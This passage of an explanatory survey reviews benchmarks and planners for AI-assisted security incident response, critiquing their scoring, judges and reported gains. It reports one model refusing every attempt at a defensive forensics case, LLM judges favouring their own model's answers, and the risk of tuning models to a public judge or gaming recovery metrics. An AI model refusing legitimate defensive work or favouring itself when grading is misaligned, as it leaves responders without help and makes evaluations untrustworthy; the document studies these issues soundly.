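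The experiments also suggest that the condition did not hold. The bound falls exponentially as the number of candidates rises, but the August 2025 paper reports that the measured rate of useless actions fell roughly linearly. The researchers attribute this to running only three simulations per candidate, and the rate dropped when they ran ten.

Differences between incidents can also make the bound fail. Suppose the model never proposes useless actions for familiar incidents but does so 80% of the time for unfamiliar ones, and half of all incidents are unfamiliar. The average rate is 40%, which suggests a 6% chance (0.4³) that all three candidates are useless. The real chance is 26%, half of the 51% (0.8³) for unfamiliar incidents. An average estimated from a mixed sample would not show this difference, and responders most need help with unfamiliar incidents.

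Harmful actions are a more basic problem. The definition of a hallucinated action covers only actions with no effect, so it excludes shutting down a healthy server, which makes the recovery longer. If such an action is possible, δ becomes negative and the condition can never hold. The guarantee therefore assumes that actions can waste time but do no other harm.

### Recovery times on recorded incidents

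The evaluation used logs of 25 incidents from four public collections, plus five false alarms. The collections label activity as harmless or malicious but contain no response plans, so the researchers wrote the ground-truth plans by hand from notes on the attacks. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026) explain this in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, which uses the same collections.

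The table gives averages over five runs, with standard deviations. It also includes ablations, which are versions of the planner with one part removed.

| System | Recovery time | Failed recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Full planner | 13.46 ± 1.09 | 3.0% |
| Planner without threat lookup | 14.68 ± 1.11 | 4.1% |
| Planner without simulations | 20.87 ± 1.85 | 7.8% |
| Planner without fine-tuning | 25.68 ± 4.88 | 12.6% |
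| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.21 ± 1.25 | 3.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) | 17.09 ± 1.43 | 4.5% |
| o3 | 17.28 ± 1.60 | 4.2% |

The headline result, recovery "up to 22%" shorter, comes from comparing the planner with o3, the slowest of the three general models. The planner's recovery time was 17% shorter than that of Gemini, the best of the three.

Without the simulations, the fine-tuned model did worse than all three general models. The researchers attribute the planner's lead to fine-tuning and planning together, and they apparently ran the general models without a similar search. So the result is good evidence for this combination of training and search, but it doesn't show that a small specialised model plans better than a large general one, because Gemini might well have won with the same search.

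The lead also depends heavily on one collection. On CSLE-IDS-2024, the planner's recovery time was 26% shorter than that of the best general model. The lead was 7% on another collection, and on the remaining two the planner was about level with its best rival. Choosing the best rival separately for each collection puts the planner at a slight disadvantage, but the differences between collections are still large. CSLE-IDS-2024 comes from Hammar's earlier research and includes attacks through three software flaws that the team also used to make its first 500 training examples.

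Hammar and colleagues report a percentage of ineffective actions for each system, such as 8.4% for the full planner and 11.1% for Gemini. In all 16 combinations of system and collection, this figure is between 4.9 and 5.2 below the recovery time in steps. A true percentage would be unlikely to follow the step count so closely. The ground-truth plans for these incidents typically have about five actions, according to *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (Gao, Hammar and Li, 2026), so the column may instead show the number of wasted steps beyond a five-step plan. In that case, more than half of the full planner's 13.46 steps are wasted.

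In a separate comparison on two simulated attacks, the planner did about as well as PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO needed 10 to 20 minutes of training for each new attack, and the planner needed none.

### What the step count leaves out

During planning, the fine-tuned model determines when the system has reached each goal. Gao and colleagues trained a model of the same size on 50,000 of the pairs, and it predicted all six values correctly in 98% of 17,600 other examples from the same mostly synthetic dataset. The result shows that the model learned how the dataset's answers describe progress, but not that it can assess the condition of a real network.

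Their prompt also tells the model that a goal can change from unmet to met but never back. On the manufacturer's file server, for example, the model could count deleting the malicious scheduled task as eviction. If the attacker had left a second task on another machine and returned an hour later, the model could not withdraw that judgement.

The number of steps is also a poor guide to elapsed time. Hammar and colleagues give an example in which assessing and containing an attack takes one minute, preserving evidence two hours, eviction and hardening 25 minutes, and restoration five minutes. Preservation is one of four steps but takes 79% of the 151 minutes. A step count also poorly reflects work that different teams do in parallel. After the WannaCry ransomware attack on Britain's health service in 2017, containment took about eight hours, patching about five days and full restoration about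 a week. Because these overlapped, the recovery took about one week instead of two.

The conference version of the planner can account for some of this by allowing partial progress towards each goal, with values between 0 and 1, and a separate time value for each action. But the researchers kept the time values of one and two in the evaluation, because real execution times vary between systems. This is a fair way to compare decisions, but "22% shorter recovery" does not necessarily mean 22% less downtime.

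The score also leaves out the time spent on planning. Gao and colleagues' method took an average of 20 minutes on a data-centre processor to produce a five-action plan. Ransomware can do a lot of damage in that time, so a responder would probably have to contain it before the plan was ready.

The score also leaves out disruption. In the CryptoDefense plan, replacing the operating system on every server counts as one step, the same as unplugging a cable. The researchers prompt the model to avoid unnecessary disruption and note that an organisation could add service availability to the score, but their reported results don't include it.

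The biggest omission is irreversible damage. A company can reach (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) even if it lost a week of orders by restoring a week-old backup, or if the attacker has already copied its customer files. Responders who wipe a disk before copying it destroy the evidence. A human expert would see that the later copy is worthless, but a model that predicts progress from the wording of each action might still mark the evidence as preserved.

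### Checking the model's predictions

The three successors all try to make the planner less dependent on the model's own predictions.

The version with consistency checks holds back when those predictions disagree. For each candidate action, the model predicts how many steps would remain afterwards. Hammar and colleagues then calculate

consistency = e^(−0.9 × variance of the predictions)

Predictions of 10, 12 and 11 steps give a consistency of 0.55, while predictions of 5, 60 and 120 give almost zero. If consistency is no higher than a chosen threshold, the planner recommends nothing. It gets outside feedback on its best candidate, adds the feedback to the prompt and tries again. The experiments used a threshold of 0.9, so the planner would have sought feedback even after predicting 10, 12 and 11 steps.

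The researchers set this threshold using 100 sets of candidates from which the planner would have chosen a useless action. No more than 5% of such sets should pass if future ones resemble these 100, which may not hold for a new kind of attack. Even then, more than 5% of the planner's recommendations can be useless, because the limit applies to the share of useless choices that pass. Suppose 30 of 100 choices would be useless, and 5% of those, or 1.5 on average, pass. If only seven of the 70 useful choices pass, 1.5 of every 8.5 recommendations are useless, or 18%.

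This version fixes the problem with harmful actions, because its definition of hallucination includes any action that fails to shorten the recovery. Its average recovery time was 12.02 steps, 26% below Gemini's 16.21. Gemini's figure is the same as in the earlier evaluation, so the general models evidently had no access to the feedback. The planner therefore had a substantial hint that they lacked, since the feedback explained in writing why an action would or would not work. The planner asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests were unnecessary.

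The consistency score contains no information about the real system, so three candidates that rest on the same wrong assumption can get a perfect score of 1. The method uses a measured state only if the feedback comes from a test on a copy of the system, which the design allows but does not require.

Gao and colleagues instead compare the model's predictions with real alerts. Their planner guesses the attacker's tactics and predicts which types of alert should follow. If the real alerts differ, GPT-5.2 suggests other tactics and the planner makes a new prediction. This checks the guess about the attack against observed evidence, but the model still judges the six recovery goals itself. The evaluation also used recorded logs, which could not change in response to the planner's actions.

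Recovery was up to 23% faster than with the same three general models from 2025. Removing the comparison with alerts made only a modest difference, perhaps because the plans were so short. GPT-5.2 both advised the planner and judged whether each action was effective. Plans that failed to recover the system scored 20, so the CryptoDefense plan without containment would score better than a successful plan that took 21 steps.

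### Running the commands in a digital twin

The most realistic of the successors, from Gao, Li and Hammar's *Agentic Incident Response through Digital Twin-Enhanced Multiscale Planning* (2026), runs its commands on a digital twin, a virtual copy of the affected system. Their twin had five servers, and they staged three attacks that compromised three, four and five of them. The attacks used weak passwords, open file shares and known software flaws.

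When several servers are compromised, the planner must decide which to recover next. It uses a map of how the attack could spread, and estimates the probability of each step by repeatedly trying it in the twin. It then simulates different orders of recovery and picks the order with the lowest expected penalty, giving more weight to delays on important servers.

For the chosen server, a fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model proposes commands, and the planner tries them in the twin. Each command gets a penalty equal to the number of seconds it took, or an infinite penalty if it doesn't run. The planner then gives the result to the model, which updates its estimate of how far the recovery has progressed.

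The comparison models were also much newer than those in the earlier tests: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. All the systems worked through the servers in the order the new planner had chosen, so the test compared only their commands. Over 50 runs of each attack, the new planner recovered the system about 90% of the time, while each general model did so less than 75% of the time. The new planner's commands also took 15.1% less time to run on average.

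The comparison also included the original Hammar planner and IRCopilot, another response agent. Both recovered the system in only 50–65% of runs. So although the Hammar planner had beaten the general models of 2025 on step counts, it had no clear lead over their successors once its commands had to work. When these two systems also had to choose the order of the servers, the new planner's commands took less than half as long as theirs.

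Gao and colleagues can measure whether a command runs and how long it takes, which is an advance on counting steps, but they still rely largely on the model to judge whether a server has recovered. In the attack on three servers, the attacker only probed two of them, but the model gave each of those two just a 58% chance of being safe. In a separate test, OpenAI's coding agent Codex compared 150 proposed actions with the correct ones and passed 85%, so that result also depends on another model's judgement.

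The reported times leave out planning, the model's computing time and the trial runs in the twin. A planner that rejected 20 commands before finding one that worked would get the same time as one that was right at the first attempt. The new planner also had an advantage in the recovery rate, because it could rehearse in the test environment. In a real incident the twin would differ from the live network, and some commands that worked in one would fail in the other.

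A stronger test would repeat the original attack after the recovery and check that the services still work for their users. The scores for containment, eviction and hardening would then depend much less on a model's assessment. The twin has the tools for this, since the researchers used it to launch the original attacks.

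## Reports and repair plans for compromised machines

After an attacker takes over a machine, responders have to work out what happened and write instructions for repairing it. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on both jobs, using copies of ten servers that the researchers had attacked themselves. This team is based mainly at the Chinese company Alibaba and is separate from the Wang team behind APTInvestBench. In SecRespond, a model earns marks for each problem it finds and each one its plan would fix, whereas Hammar and colleagues scored plans by recovery time.

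### Ten attacked servers

Each test case, which Wang and colleagues call a cyber range, began as a working cloud server. The team attacked it over the network, from first entry to final damage, and then saved its disk. Four attacks began with a weak password or an exposed service, four with a published software flaw, one with a build tool that let strangers run commands, and one with a malicious software package. Eight of the ten servers ran Linux and two ran Windows. The team chose this mix after studying alerts and scan results from 372 cloud servers that real attackers had compromised.

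The model gets a read-only copy of the disk and three files from a security product, which contain its alerts, a scan for known software flaws and a check for unsafe settings. It works in OpenCode, a widely available agent harness, with ordinary command-line tools. It must write reports on the intrusion, the software flaws and the unsafe settings, plus a repair plan.

Only 30–40% of the attacker's actions raise alerts. On one server, the attacker got in through a Redis database that had no password and installed a disguised program to mine cryptocurrency. The attacker also forged the program's file date and left behind a login key, a scheduled job, a script that runs at each remote login and another that runs when the server starts. The two alerts covered only the attacker's remote session and its outgoing connection. A model that investigated only the alerts would miss most of what responders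 needed to remove.

### Grading a repair by hand

Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each covering one thing to find or fix. A model can earn up to three points per checkpoint for detection: one for identifying the problem, one for citing specific evidence and one for linking it correctly to the attack. It can earn up to two for planning: one for a correct fix and one for a complete fix. A complete fix includes a way to check that it worked and deals with side effects and unusual cases. Some checkpoints are scored only for detection or only for planning.

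One of the Windows servers is a good example because the attack on it resembles the one on the manufacturer's file server. The attacker guessed the weak password of a helpdesk account, used a badly protected system service to gain full control, and then installed a disguised service and a scheduled task called HealthSync. Suppose a model finds the task, gives its location on the disk, explains that the attacker created it to keep access, and plans to delete it. The model also reports the weak password, with evidence, but leaves a password change out of the plan.

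| Checkpoint | Identified | Evidence | Linked to attack | Detection | Correct fix | Complete fix | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| Weak password | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 2 |

The plan's fix for the task is correct but incomplete, because it has no step to confirm that the task is gone. The model gets no planning points for the password, which is a separate checkpoint. Across the two checkpoints, the model scores 100% for detection and 25% for planning.

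That seems fair, since the attacker could sign in again. But if the model had added the confirmation step, the scheduled task would have earned full marks even though the old password still worked. This server has 20 checkpoints, not all of which have a planning score, so a plan that missed only the password could still score around 90%. A checkpoint average measures how much of the repair a model got right, but it gives no extra weight to the omission that would let the attacker back in.

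Nearly all the models found the scheduled task and the disguised service, but most missed how the attacker had got in. Only Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 proposed both fixing the weak password and tightening the permissions on the vulnerable service.

The instructions may have contributed. For the Windows servers, models had to assume that an unattended agent would immediately run every command in the plan, and they were not allowed to include commands that could lock out the administrators, such as immediately expiring a password. They could still recommend a password change as a manual step, but a cautious model might have left it out.

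The marking scheme also reduces the detection score for a checkpoint to zero if the model invents a file or a software flaw. It does the same to the planning score if the model proposes, without a warning, an action that could destroy data or interrupt a service. This is better than counting recovery steps, which doesn't measure disruption.

### Better at finding than repairing

The table shows average scores for ten of the 23 models, as percentages.

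| Model | Detection | Planning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine servers) | 79.0 | 65.7 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2 | 58.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0 | 54.3 | 23.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3 | 59.2 | 17.1 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 75.6 | 58.8 | 16.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 72.5 | 40.7 | 31.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7 | 36.0 | 34.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8 | 31.5 | 23.3 |
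| MiniMax M2.5 | 52.4 | 32.9 | 19.5 |

All 23 models scored higher for detection than for planning, and none found and fixed everything on any server. GPT-5.5 had the widest gap. On a server that the attacker entered through a well-known flaw in Log4j, a widely used software component, it scored 96.5% for detection and 33.3% for planning. On another server, it got full marks for detecting a cryptocurrency miner but averaged only 0.33 out of 2 for its plan to remove the miner.

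Wang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to unfinished fixes. Models often began with the right command, such as one to stop a malicious program, but left out the follow-up work of changing leaked passwords, blocking the attacker's connections or checking that the business's own software still ran. On a server where the attacker had escaped from a container (an isolated environment for running a program), hardly any plans included a check that the company's legitimate container would survive the clean-up. On the server with the open build tool, most models proposed removing anonymous access, but few warned that this could also lock out legitimate users.

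Part of the gap comes from the scoring, which makes it harder to score well on planning. A model that identifies every problem, cites evidence and proposes the right first fix, but never says how to check it, would get 100% for detection and 50% for planning. But the scoring doesn't fully explain GPT-5.5's 36% for planning. If a fix has to be correct before it can be complete, GPT-5.5 proposed a correct fix for between 36% and 72% of the planning checkpoints.

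The models also weren't told everything they would be marked on. The instructions for the Linux servers required a prioritised plan but didn't cover checking the repairs afterwards. Wang and colleagues gave some models written procedures from a working incident-response team, along with templates for the reports and the plan. None of this material contained answers for the ten servers. On one server, GPT-5.4's planning score rose from 26% to 83%, and GPT-5.4 Pro's rose by 52 points.

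Many models could probably write a much better plan than they did when they weren't told what to include. Some of the improvement may come from templates that match what the judges look for, but a SOC could give its model the same kind of template. Procedures can also narrow a search too much. GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points on one server and 11 on another, perhaps because it stopped after checking the categories the procedures listed.

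Price was a poor predictor of quality. An average run cost $38.81 with GPT-5.4 Pro, $8.23 with Claude Opus 4.7, $0.88 with GLM-5.1 and $0.31 with Qwen3.7 Plus.

### What the alerts missed

Models were much better at finding malicious programs, files and addresses than at finding persistence. Their average detection scores were 75.4% and 58.8%.

The effect of alerts is particularly clear on one of the Linux servers. An alert pointed to a malicious scheduled job, and all 23 models got full marks for detecting it. The attacker had also added a command to `.bashrc`, a file of commands that run when a user opens a terminal, but no alert pointed there, and 15 of the 23 models scored zero for detecting it. Another checkpoint required a thorough search of the server for persistence, and no model averaged more than 0.67 out of 3.

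Models did even worse at planning repairs. The best planning score for persistence was 49.4%, from Qwen3.7 Plus. This is partly because a model can't plan to remove something it hasn't found. But Claude Opus 4.7 scored 67.8% for detecting persistence and only 48.7% for planning its removal. The written procedures raised these scores to 88% and 75%, so a good checklist seems to help a lot with knowing where to look.

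On the same disks, Wang and colleagues also ran a conventional scanner that compares files, installed software and settings with databases of known problems. It scored 43.6% for malicious programs, files and addresses, 50.0% for software flaws and 20.7% for unsafe settings, but only 2.1% for persistence. A scheduled task may use normal system features, so a scanner that checks for known malicious files will easily miss it.

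Most models scored well above the scanner, although four scored below it on software flaws. The comparison somewhat favours the models, because they also had the security product's alerts and part of the detection score is for an explanation, which a scanner doesn't provide. The study has no score for human responders, so it can't show whether a competent analyst would do better or worse than 79% in the same time.

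### How reliable the ranking is

Claude Opus 4.7's lead depends on how the researchers handled a refusal. The model declined every attempt at the server with the malicious software package, so they averaged its scores over the other nine servers. If the refused server counted as zero, the model's averages would fall to 71.1% for detection and 59.2% for planning. It would then trail several models on detection and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on planning.

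The refused case was also one of the harder ones, so leaving it out could have raised Claude Opus 4.7's scores, but omitting it barely changed the ranking of the top models. On the other nine servers, the next-best detection score is 77.9%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and the next-best planning score is 62.5%, from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Opus 4.7 was therefore the best model when it answered, but a SOC would still need another model or a person for incidents that it refuses.

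The three model judges, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro, were also among the 23 models tested. Wang and colleagues found no noticeable favouritism towards a judge's own model family, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored near the bottom. A security expert who marked reports for 60 of the checkpoints differed from the judges by only 0.15 points on average. The large differences in the table are probably sound. But the paper doesn't report the spread across repeated runs, so the 0.2-point difference between Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.7 Max on detection means very little.

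All 23 models that SecRespond tested are general-purpose, so it offers no direct evidence about Foundation-Sec-8B, CyberPal 2.0 or any other defence-specialised model. The smaller defence-specialised models would probably struggle with the amount of work. Depending on the model, an average run took 9 to 47 steps and used about 430,000 to 1.6 million input tokens.

The results also cover only models available by July 2026. Newer versions within a family usually did better. From Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.7, for example, detection scores rose by 9.5 points and planning scores by 9.3. But Kimi K2.6 scored 7.7 points lower than Kimi K2.5 on planning, so later models are not necessarily better.

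### Twelve scenarios and 130 subtasks

Splitting an incident into smaller parts can show how close a model came to finishing. *IRCopilot* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) divided 12 scenarios from three security-exercise websites into 130 subtasks, such as reviewing user accounts, analysing scheduled tasks and handling malicious files. A model had to complete every subtask in a scenario to pass it.

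A security expert carried out each model's instructions without adding any ideas. This kept the focus on the model's judgement and avoided the problems operating tools that had held back small models on SIABench. But it also means the results don't show how well these models could work unattended.

| Model | Scenarios completed (of 12) | Subtasks completed (of 130) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1 | 76 (58%) |
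| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 85 (65%) |
| GPT-4o | 3 | 94 (72%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 108 (83%) |
| OpenAI o1 | 5 | 113 (87%) |

GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 each completed one scenario, so a pass-or-fail test would rate them equally, but DeepSeek-V3 completed nine more subtasks. OpenAI's o1 failed seven scenarios but missed only 17 subtasks, or about 2.4 per failed scenario. GPT-4 missed about five in each of its 11 failures. An analyst would have much less to add to o1's work than to GPT-4's, if they could tell which parts were missing.

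Subtasks also make it easier to see why models fail. Lin and colleagues examined all 174 subtasks that the five models missed and attributed 74 to a poor response strategy, 30 to wrong commands and 24 to overlooking important information. In one scenario, models searched the whole disk for files with names beginning with "flag", as if in a capture-the-flag contest, when they should have been following the attacker's traces.

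#### Dividing the work among four roles

IRCopilot, the system that Lin and colleagues built to address these failures, uses one language model in four roles. The Planner keeps a tree of tasks and chooses the next one. The Generator turns that task into commands, and the Analyst studies the results and adds new leads to the tree. The Reflector checks the work of the other three for mistakes. Each role has its own conversation history, so details of one command are less likely to crowd out the overall plan.

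With GPT-4o, this arrangement raised the number of completed subtasks from 94 to 128. The paper's abstract gives "sub-task completion rates" of up to 150%, which are relative to the same model working alone. GPT-4 completed about 1.5 times as many subtasks with IRCopilot as without it. The stronger models gained less because they had fewer subtasks left to complete.

The researchers then removed one role at a time from the GPT-4o version. They give the results as shares of the full system's 128 subtasks:

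- without the Reflector: 86%
- without the Generator: 70%
- without the Analyst: 48%
- without the Planner: 43%

The Planner and Analyst evidently matter most to this system. But when either was removed, it did much worse than GPT-4o on its own, which completed 94 of the 128 subtasks (73%). Removing a role therefore also impairs the remaining roles, which depend on it, so these figures probably exaggerate how much each role adds to an ordinary model.

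A better model improved results very little once the roles were in place. IRCopilot completed 129 subtasks with o1, one more than with GPT-4o, but running the 12 scenarios cost $43.52 instead of $5.23. Scores are now so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish between strong systems.

#### A high subtask score can still mean failure

The two subtasks that IRCopilot missed with GPT-4o were in different scenarios, and it failed to complete either scenario in five attempts. One subtask was to find when the attacker had read a stored encryption key. The model suggested looking for two types of Windows log entry that record general access to files, but a different type records operations on key files. IRCopilot completed the scenario's other 14 subtasks. Missing one subtask may be tolerable if it only leaves the timeline incomplete, but a missed backdoor could undo the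 rest of the response.

Lin and colleagues also tested IRCopilot on 35 practice machines, with five attempts on each, and counted a machine as passed if at least one attempt succeeded completely. They reason that several responders usually work on an incident and only one has to succeed. IRCopilot passed on 28 machines by that standard, but it succeeded in all five attempts on only 13. In a real incident, nobody would know in advance which attempt to trust, and the failed attempts might already have changed the server or destroyed evidence.

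The paper breaks down scores by difficulty but not by stage of incident response. A subtask about reading logs counts the same as one about restoring a service, so the scores can't confirm SecRespond's result that models are better at finding problems than at repairing them.

### Running the repair

SecRespond's judges read the remediation plans, but nobody runs them. A judge may accept a command that looks right but deletes the scheduled jobs of the wrong user. Running the plan would reveal the mistake, because the attacker's program would start again at its next scheduled time. It would also expose steps in the wrong order, commands that don't suit the operating system and repairs that break the company's own software. Gao and colleagues' digital twin does part of this, but a model still makes most of the judgements about recovery.

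*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) goes further, but with ordinary technical faults instead of attacks. Its 20 tasks use three working applications: an online shop, a business-management system and a workplace chat service. The researchers introduce a fault, such as a wrong setting or a small code change, while simulated users keep sending requests. An agent with limited permissions has an hour to find and repair the fault.

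When the agent has finished, a program checks the application in two ways:

- It measures speed, errors and successfully handled requests for three minutes while the simulated users continue their work.
- It restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. It also checks that the data is intact and that the agent changed only what it was allowed to.

The agent has to pass both checks, and no model judge is involved. Requiring both rules out shortcuts that might make the measurements look better, such as deleting a queue of waiting work or turning away users. Fu and colleagues also tested the tasks by confirming that a known good repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

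The best of ten combinations of model and harness passed 64.3% of the time on Incident-Arena. That is close to Claude Opus 4.7's planning score on SecRespond, but the two figures measure very different things. An Incident-Arena agent passes only if it completes the whole repair, while a SecRespond model gets credit for each part of a plan.

Research on ordinary faults also suggests that diagnosis and repair are separate skills. Fu and colleagues cite R2Act, a 2026 study in which 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still led to an invalid recovery action. They also cite DBA-Bench, where human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of faults and the best automated system repaired 17.9%. A similar comparison with human experts would be very useful for SecRespond.

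Incident-Arena's checks would not be enough to confirm recovery from an attack, because a server can handle every request quickly while an intruder still has a working password or another hidden way back in. The test would also have to repeat the original attack, as Gao and colleagues' digital twin could, try the old password, and restart the server to see whether any malicious program returned. Finally, it would have to check that responders had copied the evidence before deleting anything.

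SecRespond already has many of the necessary parts. Wang and colleagues have the scripts for their attacks and snapshots of each server from before and after the attack. They also validated repairs as a stage of building each case. They could restore the attacked server, have an agent or a person carry out a model's plan exactly as written, and then run the checks. The checkpoint scores would still help explain a failure, such as a plan that removed the scheduled task but left the helpdesk password unchanged.

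## Studies of errors in the tests themselves

Before using Incident-Arena, Fu and colleagues confirmed that a repair known to work passes its checks. This tests the scoring program, where a mistake can affect scores more than any real difference between models. A May 2026 study of a small log classifier shows how large such a mistake can be.

### Correct answers that the scoring program missed

In *When the Ruler is Broken*, Garware and Zisad (2026) re-examined their own system, OpenSOC-AI, a version of TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) fine-tuned on 450 labelled log entries. For each new log entry, the system writes a short report that includes the threat type, severity and matching ATT&CK technique. A parser then extracts these values from the report to compare them with the ground truth.

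The parser searched for the field name `THREAT_TYPE`, as in the training examples, but the model wrote `Threat Type`. The parser ignored case but didn't match a space to an underscore, so it found no threat type in any of the 50 test outputs and marked all 50 wrong without an error message.

The table shows the effect on an invented output in the model's format, for a log entry that records an SQL injection attack.

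| Line of the output | Original parser | Repaired parser |
|---|---|---|
| `Threat Type: SQL Injection - Union` | Finds nothing, marks it wrong | Reads "SQL injection", marks it correct |
| `Severity: High` | Reads "high" | Reads "high" |
| `MITRE Technique ID: T1190` | Finds nothing | Reads "T1190" |

Rescoring the same 50 outputs with the repaired parser raised measured accuracy on threat types from 0% to 76%. Accuracy on severity stayed at 58%, because both parsers could read the severity line.

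The repaired parser accepts a space, a hyphen or an underscore in field names, and it converts detailed labels into broad categories, so that "SQL Injection - Union" counts as SQL injection. Garware and Zisad blame the field name for the entire gap, but the original parser didn't convert labels either, so some of the 38 recovered answers may have needed both changes. A tolerant parser can also accept a wrong answer because it contains the right keyword. The researchers acknowledge this risk but didn't measure it.

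The error would have badly distorted a comparison with a general model. Claude Sonnet, with no extra training, got 88% of the threat types right under the repaired scoring, which put the small model 12 points behind, or six log entries. The original parser would have put it 88 points behind. This kind of scoring error is a particular risk for defence-specialised models, because fine-tuning can change how a model formats its answers. DeepHat lost marks on CTIBench for a similar reason.

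It is still unclear why the problem appeared when it did. Garware and Zisad describe the strict parser as a copy of the one in their original report, which gave 68% accuracy. Either the copy isn't exact or the first version of the model wrote its field names differently. If the second explanation is right, retraining alone can break a model's scoring.

The repaired score may also be unreliable. All 12 remaining errors were in three categories (reconnaissance, brute force and credential stuffing), where the model got nothing right. The researchers think, plausibly, that these attacks look too similar in a single log entry. But some outputs also repeated the prompt in a loop, and the researchers estimate that with four examples per category, the true accuracy in each could be as high as 60%.

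Garware and Zisad propose four rules for future tests:

- use at least 20 examples per category
- base the main score on a tolerant parser
- for any category below 50%, say whether the model gave wrong answers, gave none, or gave answers that the parser missed
- publish the model settings, the parser type and any processing of the output

They don't give the third rule's breakdown for their own three failed categories. Reading a handful of the outputs a program marked wrong takes a few minutes and would catch many of these errors.

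### The same model on different runs

A single run can also mislead. In August 2026, Cisco's threat-research group, Talos, published a trial of 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much work a model does before it answers. The trial included only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not Cisco's own Foundation-Sec-8B.

Each model received 80,054 log records covering six hours on a company network. Using ordinary command-line tools, it had to score the logs from 0 (real) to 100 (synthetic). All the logs were synthetic, so a higher score was better, but Talos told the models that the logs might be real. Talos chose this task because it requires many of the techniques used in an investigation and produces a single number.

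Four copies of the model worked separately, each instructed to act as a different kind of analyst, and Talos averaged their scores. It planned five of these four-analyst panels for each combination and reported the median. The table shows some of the results, with time and cost per panel.

| Model and effort | Median score | Lowest and highest | Minutes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ultra | 96.25 | 95.00–98.00 | 33.7 | $55.48 |
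| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 90.00 | 88.75–92.75 | 31.5 | $53.88 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, xhigh | 92.75 | 92.00–95.75 | 24.7 | $38.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high | 87.25 | 70.25–89.50 | 16.9 | $28.58 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 73.00 | 57.25–77.50 | 5.8 | $5.45 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, ultra | 58.75 | 48.25–71.50 | 23.2 | $18.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 65.00 | 53.00–76.00 | 4.7 | $2.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 58.25 | 46.00–74.00 | 3.2 | $0.39 |

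Sol's median score was 14 points higher at high effort than at low effort. But its worst high-effort panel scored 70.25 and its best low-effort panel scored 77.50, so a tester who ran each setting once could have ranked low effort above high effort.

More effort usually cost more, but it didn't reliably improve the score. Sol scored lower at max than at the cheaper xhigh setting, and Luna's score fell with every increase in effort. Claude Opus 4.8 gained eight points between medium and high, then lost 9.5 at xhigh. Some of these reversals could be due to chance. For example, Terra's score ranges at low and ultra overlap heavily. Ultra cost about eight times as much as low, with no visible benefit.

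Higher effort also made some models less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always followed the required output format at low and medium effort, but broke it in 10 of 27 attempts at high effort and 15 of 29 at max. Talos treated these answers as unusable, which is reasonable if software will read them, but a human analyst might have understood them.

A model's results can vary between runs even with its deliberate randomness turned off, and one wrong command early in an investigation can change everything that follows. Jajodia and colleagues ran GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times on SIABench, with settings meant to produce the same output each time. The results still varied, and GPT-4o's varied more on the harder tasks.

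The Talos scores are a weak guide to incident-response skill. All the logs were synthetic, so a model that called every set synthetic would have scored 100. Talos would need to include real logs to measure how often models wrongly call them synthetic. Every panel also examined the same logs, so the spread in scores does not show how a model would do on other data.

Talos recommends its method more than its ranking. It suggests that a SOC test models several times on its own typical cases, using the prompts and tools it plans to use, and record cost, time, consistency and the share of usable answers as well as quality. In Talos's own trial, prompts that assigned the role of "threat hunter" typically scored five points higher than those that assigned the role of "detection engineer" under otherwise identical conditions.

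### Models that grade models

A parser can't mark an investigation report or a repair plan, so many tests use a language model as the judge. *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, from SentinelLABS, the research group of the security company SentinelOne, criticises this practice. It reviewed ExCyTIn-Bench, CTIBench and two collections of tests from Meta, CyberSOCEval and CyberSecEval 3. It found that all four use language models to write questions or mark answers, and that the judge often comes from the same vendor as a model under test. The judging instructions are public, so a developer could tune a model to score well with a particular judge.

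The article's summary exaggerates in saying that all current benchmarks use models to evaluate models. The article itself describes CTIBench and CyberSOCEval as using models to write the questions but a program to score the answers. The risk is different there, because the questions may contain mistakes by the model that wrote them or favour models from the same family.

Experiments in other fields support the concern about judges. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had 12 models mark answers against lists of yes-or-no criteria. In two of their tests a program could also check every criterion, so they knew which of the judges' passes were wrong. They calculated

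self-preference = share of its own failures that a judge passes ÷ average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

A value of 1 means the judge treats its own work like anyone else's. On a coding test, the value was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 judged 97% of the criteria correctly, so a judge can be accurate overall and still strongly favour itself. The effect was much smaller on a test of following instructions, where only two of the 12 judges clearly favoured their own answers. On medical conversations, where the criteria were more subjective, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points. A shift of that size would reorder the leading models on SecRespond, although Wang and colleagues found little sign of one.

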